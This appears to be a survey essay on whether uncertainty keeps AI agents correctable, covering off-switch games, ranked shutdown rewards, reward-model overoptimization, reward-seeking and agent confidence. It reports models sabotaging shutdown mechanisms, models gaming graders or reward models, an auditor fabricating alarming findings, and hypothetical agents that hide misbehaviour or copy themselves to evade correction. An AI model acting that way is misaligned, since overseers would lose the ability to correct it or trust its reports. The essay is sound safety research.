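The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one goal but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts out unsure and learns about the goal from her behaviour. In the 2016 version of the off-switch game, the robot's beliefs are given rather than learned. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) treats the game more rigorously by letting chance decide the action's value and whether the human is rational. But the robot still doesn't learn from the human's choices, and the irrational human always picks the worse option, which few people do.

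Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add the learning. Their human first reveals some of her preferences by choosing between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much she values each option, then proposes a change from what she does now. It can make the change, do nothing or defer to her. Their human can also be "bounded-rational", which means that she makes mistakes mostly when two options are close in value. They prove the following results for when the robot should defer:

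| | Robot certain of her preferences | Robot unsure of her preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Human who sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the robot is unsure enough to outweigh her errors |

Real people err, so the bottom row is the one that applies in practice. There, a robot defers only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty does not guarantee that it will. Asking also takes up the human's time. When Benavoli and colleagues account for this, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational human. In the attic example, the robot that is 90% sure would stop consulting even a rational owner if the question left her worse off by more than 1.2.

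Benavoli and colleagues then simulated 1,000 humans, each of whom made 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's preferences, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred. Three robots that kept an approximate probability distribution all deferred some of the time, and the crude approximations led to nearly the same decisions as the most accurate one. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not build assistants that make only single best estimates, though a designer could still add a separate rule that makes such an assistant ask the human. The simulation illustrates their theorem but does not test it on a real system. It is still encouraging that rough estimates of uncertainty were enough to make the robots sometimes defer, because large networks are likely to provide only rough estimates.

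Developers often train chatbots by showing people two answers and requiring them to pick the better one. Someone who cannot rank the two may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that such inconsistent choices make her look error-prone to the robot, which weakens its reason to defer to her. They recommend letting people say that two options are not comparable.

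### When the human and the robot know different things

The games so far assume that the human knows everything she needs to judge the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't, but it knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

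| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, unknown code is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

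The human and the assistant do better if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. When it asks, she knows the code is for 2.0, so she can refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0. The average result rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. An assistant with exactly the same goal as the human therefore sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and it is unsure which action is best.

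Garber and colleagues prove that if either the human or the assistant knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without any loss. They also find cases where the assistant defers less when the human learns more, when the assistant has less information, or when the two can exchange short messages. Extra information or communication never makes the human worse off on average if both sides play their best joint strategy. But developers who give an overseer better information to make an assistant defer more could instead make it defer less.

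Garber and colleagues assume that asking the human questions has no downside, that there is only one decision to make, and that the human is rational. They also assume that the assistant has the right goal, which is why bypassing the human does her no harm on average, but the off switch matters most when the assistant has the wrong goal.

### When the robot's beliefs leave out the truth

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies robots whose beliefs about the goal contain a programming error. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for a type of assistance game.) Carey's robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value the risky action has.

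There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. This robot is still unsure about θ, but by its formula the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice. In 5% of games, the robot has the faulty formula and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. Averaged over all games, these losses come to 2.5 per game. She can gain at most 2 in any game, so she would be better off without the robot.

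Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot ignores an order to shut down because it expects continuing to be better whatever the value of θ, so it can only interpret the order as a human mistake.

Carey also tests some fixes. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can request the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. The human then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can give the order, it takes that route and the loss returns. Another fix is to reward the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a working robot shut down when it has useful work to do. A reward that exactly matches what the robot would earn by carrying on works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's earnings, but fails if avoiding it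 increases them at all, for instance because the robot can reuse the switch's parts.

The theorem from the off-switch game does not cover these cases, because it assumes the robot's probabilities are correct given the evidence. Carey calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button", because people want an off switch for when everything else has failed, and those failures may include the robot's probabilities.

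Carey's examples do not show how common such errors would be. A robot that gave some probability to a sign error in its own formula would have a reason to accept correction, but the next error might be one it had not allowed for. Carey doubts that designers can cover every error that matters, since a computer cannot reason through all possible worlds and goals. He would prefer a system that stays safe as long as one small, carefully checked component works.

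### Fully updated deference

Even a robot with no such errors will become more certain as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Suppose the attic robot could instead disable its switch, look inside the boxes and then decide. If it starts with even odds and its owner errs 10% of the time, waiting for her is worth 5 − 1.1 = 3.9. Looking inside is worth 5, minus the value lost in the time it takes. The robot does better to disable the switch if that loss is less than 1.1.

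Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this is a general flaw, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. A robot defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn by observing them, it has no reason to defer, and it acts on its final estimate as if that were a fixed goal. A capable robot can foresee this, so it may resist shutdown while it is still unsure, in order to finish learning and then act. If its final estimate is wrong, people will want to correct it, and the robot will resist as if its designers had given it the wrong goal from the start.

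*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay that includes an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts to make blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two equally likely theories. A wrong guess would be worth nothing, so letting people switch it off is better than guessing if people on their own would achieve at least half of what the AI could achieve if it knew the answer. But it would do better still to refuse, find out which of the two people want, and make that. The AI never considers that people might want neither, because none of its theories allows for this.

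A contributor to the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts the central point that giving an agent several possible reward functions instead of one affects its behaviour only while it can still learn something about which one is right.

Ivan Vendrov replied that this is not a separate objection to assistance games. In Yudkowsky's worked example, the AI gives zero probability to what people actually want. Any supporter of the approach would agree that the AI must give the truth some probability, however hard that is to arrange in practice. Suppose it does, and it refuses to shut down because it expects to serve people better by continuing. If that expectation is correct, people gain from the refusal. The attic robot that looks inside the boxes gets its owner a better result, 5 instead of 3.9. If the expectation is wrong, there must be some reason why such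 a capable system has a false belief. Vendrov suggested a programming error, which could defeat almost any safety method, or competition between developers that favours systems good at getting things done over systems with accurate beliefs. He did not conclude that assistance games would work, and he suspected that they might turn a hard problem into an impossible one.

Russell similarly argued, in the exchange with Yudkowsky, that an AI could become sure that people want something as bad as a world full of paperclips only if its designers had given every better theory zero probability. Even if they had left out the exact truth, he said, a theory only 0.1% off would give people at least 99.9% of the benefit. Yudkowsky answered that the AI need not be certain, because it will stop asking as soon as it expects no more useful evidence. He also argued that any learning rule people currently know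 how to write would settle on an estimate of their values so wrong that acting on it would be disastrous. The essay identifies the main disagreement as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Neither side proves its case, but Carey's sign error shows that such a model is at least possible.

Commenting on Vendrov's reply, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he thought was still in dispute. Uncertainty does not keep an agent correctable after it has learned all it can, so someone still has to write a learning procedure that would arrive at the right values given unlimited evidence. Many researchers consider this very hard, and had hoped that an agent open to correction would make it unnecessary. Christiano thought there was still reason for optimism if agents were far from learning all they can, or if such a procedure could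 be found. He understood Russell to expect that cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that the best available procedure would always be good enough. Christiano found this most plausible if it only had to hold for a brief period, or if AI did much of the cognitive science. Vendrov largely agreed, and thought even a temporary solution would be very valuable because it would let people use more capable systems safely and gain time.

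Christiano also doubted that the approach addresses the worst dangers. People obviously do not want an AI to murder everyone, so uncertainty about what they want is probably not why an AI would do it. He thought uncertainty about goals is more useful against failures that come from misunderstanding people.

### Agents that keep learning from dissatisfaction

Another proposal is to keep correcting an agent's reward while the agent is in use. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from the measured results of their actions, over months or years. An agent that helps someone get fit might be rewarded based on the person's heart rate, sleep and step count. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and a second learning process would use those reports to adjust how the measurements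 are combined. Silver and Sutton write that the reward could adapt in this way "to identify and correct any misalignment".

In a podcast, Silver applied the idea to the paperclip story. He said that a system whose overall goal is human well-being, and which understands signals of distress, would change course as soon as making paperclips began to upset people. He added that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

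In an assistance game such as the off-switch game, the owner's objection helps the robot achieve a goal it already has. In the main version of Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user's dissatisfaction changes the reward itself. An agent that plans to earn as much as possible under its present reward could lose by that change, so it has a reason to prevent it. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one could also treat the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward. That would give the agent a reason to pay attention to complaints, but also a reason to stop people from making them.

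The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that neither version would work for a very capable agent. If the reward counts steps recorded by a fitness tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts real exercise, the agent can force the user to exercise. If it counts reported satisfaction, the agent can pressure the user into giving good reports. Switching between rewards doesn't help if each one has a flaw like these.

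Byrnes accepts that developers can fix such problems today by switching an agent off, changing its reward and retraining it. He expects this to fail once an agent can anticipate the correction and plan around it, for example by behaving well until nobody can stop it. Learning from the user's distress would also come too late if the agent had already copied itself to other computers.

Byrnes's argument concerns future agents that learn mostly from rewards, unlike today's chatbots, which he thinks get most of their good behaviour from imitating human text. Silver and Sutton offer a brief sketch without experiments, so neither their proposal nor his objection has much evidence behind it. His central point is still convincing, because continual learning lets people correct a cooperative agent but gives an uncooperative one no reason to accept correction.

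### Putting shutdown first

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction if its beliefs allow for the mistake it is making and a person's decision is the best evidence it can get about that mistake. Both conditions often hold in ordinary assistance, such as when a robot knows roughly what people want but has to ask what to do with the boxes in an attic. They do not both hold when an agent is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to be able to switch it off.

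Two works from 2025 therefore treat shutdown as a separate goal that always outranks the agent's task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* considers environments where an agent can switch itself off or permanently replace its reward with a large constant. It proves that no single reward can make the agent meet all five of a standard set of conditions for corrigibility in every such environment. It proposes several ranked rewards instead, so that the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety rewards.

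Benavoli and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent doesn't have to be unsure about its task to accept shutdown, provided it ranks obeying a shutdown order above any task, however valuable. An ordinary reward instead gives obedience a finite value, say 100, so the agent will disobey for a task worth 101. But Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the strict ranking would be hard to learn from examples of people's choices, since people want a shutdown only when they have asked for one.

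Telling a system to obey is not enough to create such a ranking. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. The developer writes the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's message. Yet most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. These models were not playing an assistance game, so the experiments do not test whether uncertainty about goals would have helped.

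A ranked shutdown rule requires less of designers than a complete account of human values, and it is closer to the small, checkable component that Carey wanted. But his robot that found a way around the switch had also been hard-coded to obey. So the rule has to cover both the shutdown order and actions that would prevent people from giving it.

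## Does modelling uncertainty about reward stop an agent from gaming it?

Chatbot developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, the usual formula predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

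A reward model makes mistakes, and training rewards the chatbot for exploiting them. Answers that exploit a mistake often look unlike the ones people compared to train the reward model, so its estimates for them should be uncertain. Researchers have therefore tried lowering an answer's score when its estimated reward is uncertain.

### How optimization finds errors

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. Suppose 99% of a chatbot's answers are ordinary. Their true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 9, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% are worthless, but they have a confident tone that the reward model mistakes for excellence, so it gives them 10. On average, the returned answer then does as follows:

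| Answers to choose from | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

Choosing among ten answers helps, because the best of ten ordinary answers is usually good. With 100 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is worthless, and the program always picks a worthless answer when there is one. A reward model that is right 99% of the time therefore becomes useless when the program chooses among enough answers. Researchers call this overoptimization, which means the score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. Training the chatbot's weights has the same effect, because the chatbot learns to write the highest-scoring kind of answer more often.

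The standard defence is to penalize the chatbot for moving away from the model it started as. Developers measure the distance by KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the text that the new model writes. If the old model would have given a certain answer one time in 1,000 and the new one always gives it, the divergence is ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. The penalty discourages improvements as much as it discourages strange answers.

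### Penalizing disagreement

An ensemble of reward models offers a more selective defence. Suppose three reward models score two answers:

| | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless answer | 12, 8, 1 | 7 | 1 | −3.3 |
| Good answer | 6, 7, 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |

The worthless answer has the higher average because two of the models score it too highly. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models, ranks the good answer higher. Both rules are pessimistic, like the worst-case planning of the agents with mentors, but about the reward instead of the world.

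Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first study of this idea for language models trained by RLHF, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they followed an earlier experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues and used a large reward model, with 7 billion weights, in place of human judges. They trained much smaller reward models on its preferences and combined them in ensembles of five. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, to match roughly how often human annotators disagree.

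The first test used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question. Ensembles improved the final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Quality never started to fall when the ensemble used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it did fall when the ensemble used the plain average and the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent when Coste and colleagues trained the chatbot's weights. The two pessimistic rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which made the chatbot noticeably worse. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the chatbot. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computation by giving one reward model three separate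 scoring layers, and this also reduced overoptimization.

These are strong results, but the experiment favoured the method. The "human" was a neural network, and the smaller reward models that imitated it differed from one another mainly by chance. With real people, all the reward models may make the same mistake.

### Errors that every reward model shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles on human preference data to find out how much the members of an ensemble differ. Most researchers build an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained language model several times. Eisenstein and colleagues instead pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each model five times, giving them 25 reward models for every task and size.

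The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more once a chatbot had been optimized against one of them. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same answers. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single models.

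But even the more varied ensembles did not stop the gaming. In one case, every member gave a high score to a long reply that failed to answer the question. Chatbots trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality. Measuring disagreement cannot reveal these errors because all the members made them. If the three reward models in the example had all given the worthless answer a score of 12, its penalty would have been zero.

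*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, training against its average score approaches the result of training against a fixed reward. That fixed reward is the true one if the members' errors are independent and cancel out, but if the members share a bias, adding more of them doesn't remove it. An ensemble is therefore good at revealing gaps in what its members learned from limited data, but poor at revealing mistakes in the data itself.

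Work from late 2026 suggests that a single well-calibrated judge can also provide a useful reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, using as the reward the confidence of a judge that never saw the correct answers. The model improved as much as one trained with the answer key, and did 4 percentage points better than one trained on random rewards, which hardly improved. It showed no sign of having learned to exploit the judge. This method uses uncertainty differently from a disagreement penalty, and mathematics suits it unusually well because researchers can check the judge's calibration against an answer key, which doesn't exist for questions such as whether advice is wise.

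Changing what the judge is asked to do has helped in other cases. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation separately, and the auditor gamed both, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. Asking a judge which of two investigations was better was harder to game. Rosu and Wang also had to include models without hidden bad behaviour in training to keep the auditor from raising false alarms.

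### Staying close to an uncertain imitator

The KL penalty also has a weakness, and in this case uncertainty causes it. Developers usually start RLHF from a base model that has learned to predict human text, and they hope the penalty will keep the chatbot close to how people behave. But they can only measure the chatbot's distance from an imitation of people. A penalty measured against real people would be a strong safeguard, because anything a person would never do has zero probability, and an agent that did it would incur an infinite penalty.

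Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a Bayesian imitator is a poor substitute for the person it imitates when an agent is penalised for departing from that person's behaviour. The imitator learns from how the person acts in familiar situations, so it is uncertain how they would act in a new one. Suppose it gives a 1-in-1,000 probability to the hypothesis that, after some unprecedented event, the person will do nothing but pursue reward. An agent can then wait for the event and pursue only reward for the rest of its existence. The total penalty is at most 6.9 nats, because the imitator gives the whole course of action a probability of at least 1 in 1,000.

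The proof uses the same kind of hypothesis as Golden Handcuffs, except that the person rather than the world changes after event E and starts to maximize reward. Past observations again cannot rule this out, so the hypothesis keeps a share of the probability that depends only on how many bits the change adds to its program. Hypotheses like this made the agent in Golden Handcuffs avoid new events, but here they let the agent behave, with little penalty, in ways no human would.

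More human data hardly helps, because it rules out hypotheses about events that have already happened, but simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

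Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral itself played the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped the agent's KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With the 20-nat cap, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and because these exchanges were short, many more of them fit in the conversation. Silence was unlikely at first and used much of the allowed divergence, but once the pattern was established, the base model predicted that it would continue, so staying silent added almost no divergence.

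A limit of 10 nats on divergence from the base model would let an agent always do something that the base model does in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The agent could therefore stay within 10 nats of the base model, which imitates people, while being much further from real people. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained base model to the agent with a 20-nat limit 89% of the time. The agent was no less silent in longer conversations with the same total limit, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to limit the total divergence, not the divergence per word.

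The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian imitator, and a rude teacher is very different from an agent that seizes control of its reward. The experiment does confirm that an optimizer can find a simple behaviour to which an imitator assigns low probability, and then make it the norm.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. Suppose that under one hypothesis a teacher replies 90% of the time and otherwise stays silent, and under another the teacher always replies. An imitator that averaged the two equally would stay silent 5% of the time. The pessimistic imitator replies 90% of the time, asks for help the other 10%, and never stays silent. If one of the hypotheses is correct, the agent cannot take an action that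 the person would never take.

Nobody has yet found a practical way to build this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. An ensemble might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that its members cover all the important possibilities. The shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found are a good reason for that caution. The design would also limit how far an agent could improve on its human examples.

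### Models that aim at the grader

In the experiments so far, training reinforced behaviour that exploited a mistake in the reward, whether or not the model had any concept of reward. A capable language model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. In one test, researchers asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number. Stray metadata suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

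This is called reward-seeking, and it differs from gaming the reward, also known as reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives examples of each without the other. A game-playing agent learned to spin its boat in circles for points, which was reward hacking by a system with no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model might decide not to cheat on a programming test because a grader would probably notice, so it behaves well only as long as it expects someone to check.

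Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to distinguish reward-seeking from a wish to help. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and reports. The first copy was taught that its grader rewards one style of Python code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the second was taught the reverse. If the first copy then used the first style 80% of the time and the second copy used it 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

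They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against both users and developers. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small, so the models had not simply become more obedient. In one further test, a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had little effect on the early version's honesty but a large effect on the late version's.

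To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. In one coding test its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 before that training. But reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the original finding, but it leaves open which kinds of training cause the problem.

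Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. Suppose developers spend 1,000 training updates on a single task. A trick that fools only that task's grader has 1,000 chances to be reinforced. If they spread the updates over 100 tasks, each such trick has about ten chances, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards still has 1,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, this habit can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is diverse enough.

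Sincerely trying to do what people want is also a general strategy, and it benefits from variety in the same way. But reward-seeking scores higher wherever a grader makes mistakes. Uncertainty methods could reduce this advantage, because cheating is rewarded less often if an ensemble gives low scores to doubtful answers.

That would weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking without removing it. When a reward-seeking model behaves well because it expects to be graded, its answers are good, and every reward model in an ensemble can correctly give them a high score. Højmark and colleagues point out that training against bad behaviour may then teach the model only what the grader punishes. The model would also take an uncertainty penalty into account. The ensemble experiments measured the quality of the answers, which cannot show whether a model's goal is to help or to get a high score.

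An agent's uncertainty does not stop it from gaming its reward unless it is uncertain about what people want. The robot in an assistance game has this uncertainty and treats people's reactions as evidence of what they want. A reward-seeking model may be unsure only about what its grader rewards, and learning more about that makes it better at scoring well with the grader. Its uncertainty might keep it honest when a grader could be watching, but would give it no reason to be honest otherwise.

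A more direct approach is to find out which traits training is about to spread and change the training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small-scale example. The developers of the language model Beam predicted how behaviours would spread during reinforcement learning from how common each one was beforehand and how much extra reward it earned. They then used filters and changes to the reward to suppress unwanted habits, such as needless formatting. Reward-seeking can be harder to detect in a model's text than needless formatting, because a reward-seeking model's answers can look exactly like those of a model that means well.

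## Do today's language-model agents know when they are likely to fail?

An agent that asks for help or stops when it is unsure is safer only if it is unsure at the right times. The theorems about mentors assume that it is, but the agent in CoinRun ran past the coin without any sign of doubt. The problem is more pressing for language-model agents because people already let them browse the web, write code and deal with customers. A language model's confidence is a useful guide to whether its answer to a single question is right, but halfway through a long task, it often predicts whether the agent will succeed only slightly better than chance.

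### Single questions

A language model answers a multiple-choice question by giving each letter a probability and picking the highest. Plaut had often heard that these probabilities were well calibrated, and just as often that they were overconfident, so he, Khanh Nguyen and Tu Trinh tested 15 language models on five sets of questions.

Base models are well calibrated, but the further training that turns them into chatbots spoils their calibration, even in the more capable chatbots. This training seems to distort a model's information about its own uncertainty without erasing it, because the probabilities a chatbot gives its answers still help to separate right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that gave 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but anyone who knew the pattern could pick out all its mistakes. Plaut and his colleagues found that the probabilities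 predicted correctness in both base models and chatbots, and did so better in more capable models.

AUROC is the usual measure of how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For an agent that has to decide when to ask for help, a high AUROC matters more than good calibration. If confidence is always too high, developers can compensate by raising the threshold below which the agent asks, but no threshold will help if confidence is unrelated to success.

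### Why training encourages guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models teaches them to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns it 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing never scores worse, however low the chance of being right, so developers who choose and train models by these scores will end up with models that guess.

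The proposed remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and announce the penalty in advance. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than 90%. Below that, the model scores better on average by saying "I don't know".

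The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of chatbots' overconfidence comes from scoring. It is consistent with the contrast between base models and chatbots. Training penalizes a base model heavily whenever it gives a low probability to the word that comes next, so it doesn't reward overconfidence. The same argument applies to agents, since rewarding an agent only for finished tasks encourages it to continue when it should stop.

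### Halfway through a long task

To judge whether it will fail, an agent in the middle of a task has to predict what it will do next and how the world will respond, whereas a model rating its confidence in a single answer is judging something it has already produced. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent starts out unsure of the dates and the budget, but this doesn't mean it is likely to fail, because it can ask. Looking inside the model also won't measure the uncertainty that comes from the customer and the airline's database.

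The standard methods also become harder to use. Many leading models don't provide their output probabilities, and running a long task many times to see whether the results agree takes too much computation. A model can still state its confidence, but this tends to become too high as the record of the conversation grows. Oh and colleagues tested three measures of uncertainty on customer-service tasks in retail and telecoms, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. The AUROC ranged from 0.47, which is no better than chance, to 0.69.

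*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of when an agent's confidence becomes informative. It tested five models with publicly available weights on difficult questions that take many web searches to answer, and had each agent state its confidence at every step. Halfway through, the agents were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. No measure had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point, and none reached 0.70 even when 90% of the run was over. At the final step, the AUROC of stated confidence jumped to 0.85. The agents were still overconfident, at 65% on average, but their confidence had become a good guide to which answers were wrong.

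Li and colleagues think this happens because agents keep changing direction. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors and was 70% confident. It switched to Nobel laureates, then combined the clues, and its confidence fell to 55% just before it found the right man. Its early confidence was about searches it later abandoned. In the set of questions this one came from, 87% of runs included at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5. Confidence was almost uncorrelated with success in the five steps before the last switch, but moderately correlated by five steps after it. The pattern held for both easy and hard questions, though it doesn't prove that switching is the cause.

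The agent's confidence halfway through a run would be little help to a supervisor. If she stepped in whenever it was below 90%, she would catch 96% of the runs that were going to fail, but she would also interrupt about 93% of all runs. Li and colleagues found that letting the agent finish, then starting again if its final confidence was low, gave more correct answers than making it stop and reconsider along the way, for a similar number of steps.

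Starting again is a good policy for web searches because they leave nothing behind, but it cannot undo a payment to the wrong person. Encouragingly, confidence was more informative in a set of command-line tasks, where actions change files and earlier steps constrain later ones. The agents also changed direction less often in these tasks, as the explanation predicts. Halfway through, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested, which is better than chance but still a weak basis for deciding which irreversible actions to allow.

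### Does confidence beat counting steps?

An agent in difficulty usually takes longer, so the number of steps it has taken is itself a clue that it will fail. Lin and colleagues used this as a benchmark for stated confidence. At each step they asked an agent for its probability of eventual success, then compared the answer with a simple formula that used only the step number. They ran one model on questions that needed a few searches and two others on a simulated household with a limit of 50 steps. The AUROC came out as follows:

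| Model and task | Stated confidence | Step number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, search questions | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | 0.29 | 0.77 |

In the household tasks, a supervisor would have done much better relying on a counter than on what the agent said. Llama's confidence was misleading because it tended to be lower in successful runs than in failed ones.

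These are fairly small models, so Lin and colleagues repeated the search questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered more of them correctly than the Qwen model (72% vs. 66%), but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.25 vs. 0.13), and it was overconfident at every step. Its confidence still ranked the runs better than the step number, which was almost uninformative because nearly all the runs were short. Whether an agent's confidence adds information beyond the step number therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so developers have to measure it for each use.

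The link between run length and failure can also make a method look better than it is. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested the common method of multiplying an agent's confidence values across steps. On household tasks with GPT-5.1, the combined score had an AUROC of at least 0.90. When Matsnev replaced every confidence value with a random number, the AUROC was still above 0.91. The score was detecting long runs, and the agent's confidence contributed little or nothing.

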